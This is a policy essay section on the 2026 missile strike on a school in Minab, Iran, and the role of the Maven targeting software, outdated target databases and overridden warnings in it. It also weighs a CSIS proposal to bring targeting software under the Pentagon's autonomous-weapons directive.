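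### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Video places an American Tomahawk missile at the base that day, and according to Just Security, no other country in the war is known to operate them.

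Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Within a week, the first two stages of the Pentagon's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Four months after the strike, the government had neither accepted blame nor published its findings (Associated Press, 2026), and the findings were still unpublished in late November. President Trump said that old intelligence might have been a cause but doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

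Nearly every account agrees that the target information was out of date. Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry traced the error to old target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti describes how such an entry could survive. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, keeps a list of targets that analysts have built up over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite images showed that the site had new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, attributes the error to poorly connected databases and a missed note that the site was a school.

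The dispute is about software's role. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that people made the error and AI probably would not have, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. An internal American report called it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that the military did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-based tools for this strike. By contrast, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an analysis that blames the system around the language model, but not the model itself. According to that analysis, Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it into a highly accelerated process in which nobody verified it.

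In the most telling account, Cohen reports that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This account relies on three anonymous sources, but it is compatible with the other two. Together, they describe analysts who let an entry go out of date, software that made it possible to strike a thousand targets in a day, and commanders who chose speed over checking.

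If that is right, the software gave a clear warning, as it should have, and people overruled it. Requiring a human in the loop would not have helped, because a person was already reviewing the target, which the system listed as valid. Even the directive's fuller standard might not have prevented the strike, because commanders exercised judgment and judged badly. A rule against approving any target with an expired entry would have done more than another approval step.

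According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the strike did not cross the company's red lines, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". That is a correct reading of Anthropic's terms, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, but it settles very little about responsibility for the strike, because the final decision depended on all the earlier ones.

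Elish's pattern only partly fits this case. Officials have not publicly blamed any individual operator, and the leaks point to senior commanders. The blame falls instead on "human error", a general phrase that could equally cover an analyst's oversight, a commander's haste or a badly built database. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the entire targeting process, including the stages where software classifies objects. The argument relies on an article of the protocol that the United States never joined, but it accurately describes where the checking failed.

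Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". By early July the military had not ordered the third stage of its standard assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. An American official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it. Cohen's sources said Central Command had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Amnesty reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation.

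Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Some targeting experts also want software to check automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. These measures are sensible, because a computer can easily spot a school in a public listing. They use machines to check what people have entered, whereas oversight is usually understood as people checking machines. But if the reports about Minab are right, the system already had alerts, so new ones will help only if commanders cannot dismiss them as easily.

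### Treating the software as a weapon

In July 2026 Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS proposed a way to bring such software under the directive. They point out that the directive's test is about function, meaning who selects and engages the target, but people apply it to the drone or missile that carries out the attack. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

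They want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy at once, because Russia is already learning from using it in Ukraine. But they think a definition that covers only the munition leaves out the place where lethal decisions will increasingly be made, and so exempts it from testing and accountability. They expect that software will soon select and engage targets without an operator.

The proposal would work well for that future software. A program that chose targets and sent armed drones after them by itself would need the senior officials' approval, regardless of what the drones could do on their own. The existing definition arguably covers this case, as well as a model running in the cloud, but programme offices may not read it that way.

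The proposal would do less about Minab. Software that waits for a person's approval does not select and engage targets without further intervention, so it would not be autonomous under the new definition either. At most it would count as semi-autonomous, which would not require senior review. Even that would be an improvement, because the directive's general rules would then apply. Those rules require realistic testing and data sources that staff can audit, and the Minab entry needed such an audit.

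Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This is much broader than their definition and would be hard to limit. The database with the outdated entry also led to deaths, and so, in a sense, did the software that scheduled the ships. A separate rule for programs that propose targets might be easier to apply. It could set a maximum age for intelligence, require tests with real operators under time pressure, and require a record of every overridden warning.

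Any such rule would have to account for constantly changing models. In his CSIS analysis, Allen warned that requiring a full review each time a machine-learning model is retrained could become an insurmountable barrier, and suggested that officials instead approve the procedure for testing updates. A better rule is more urgent now that Maven is no longer an experiment. In March 2026, within weeks of the strike on Minab, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans.
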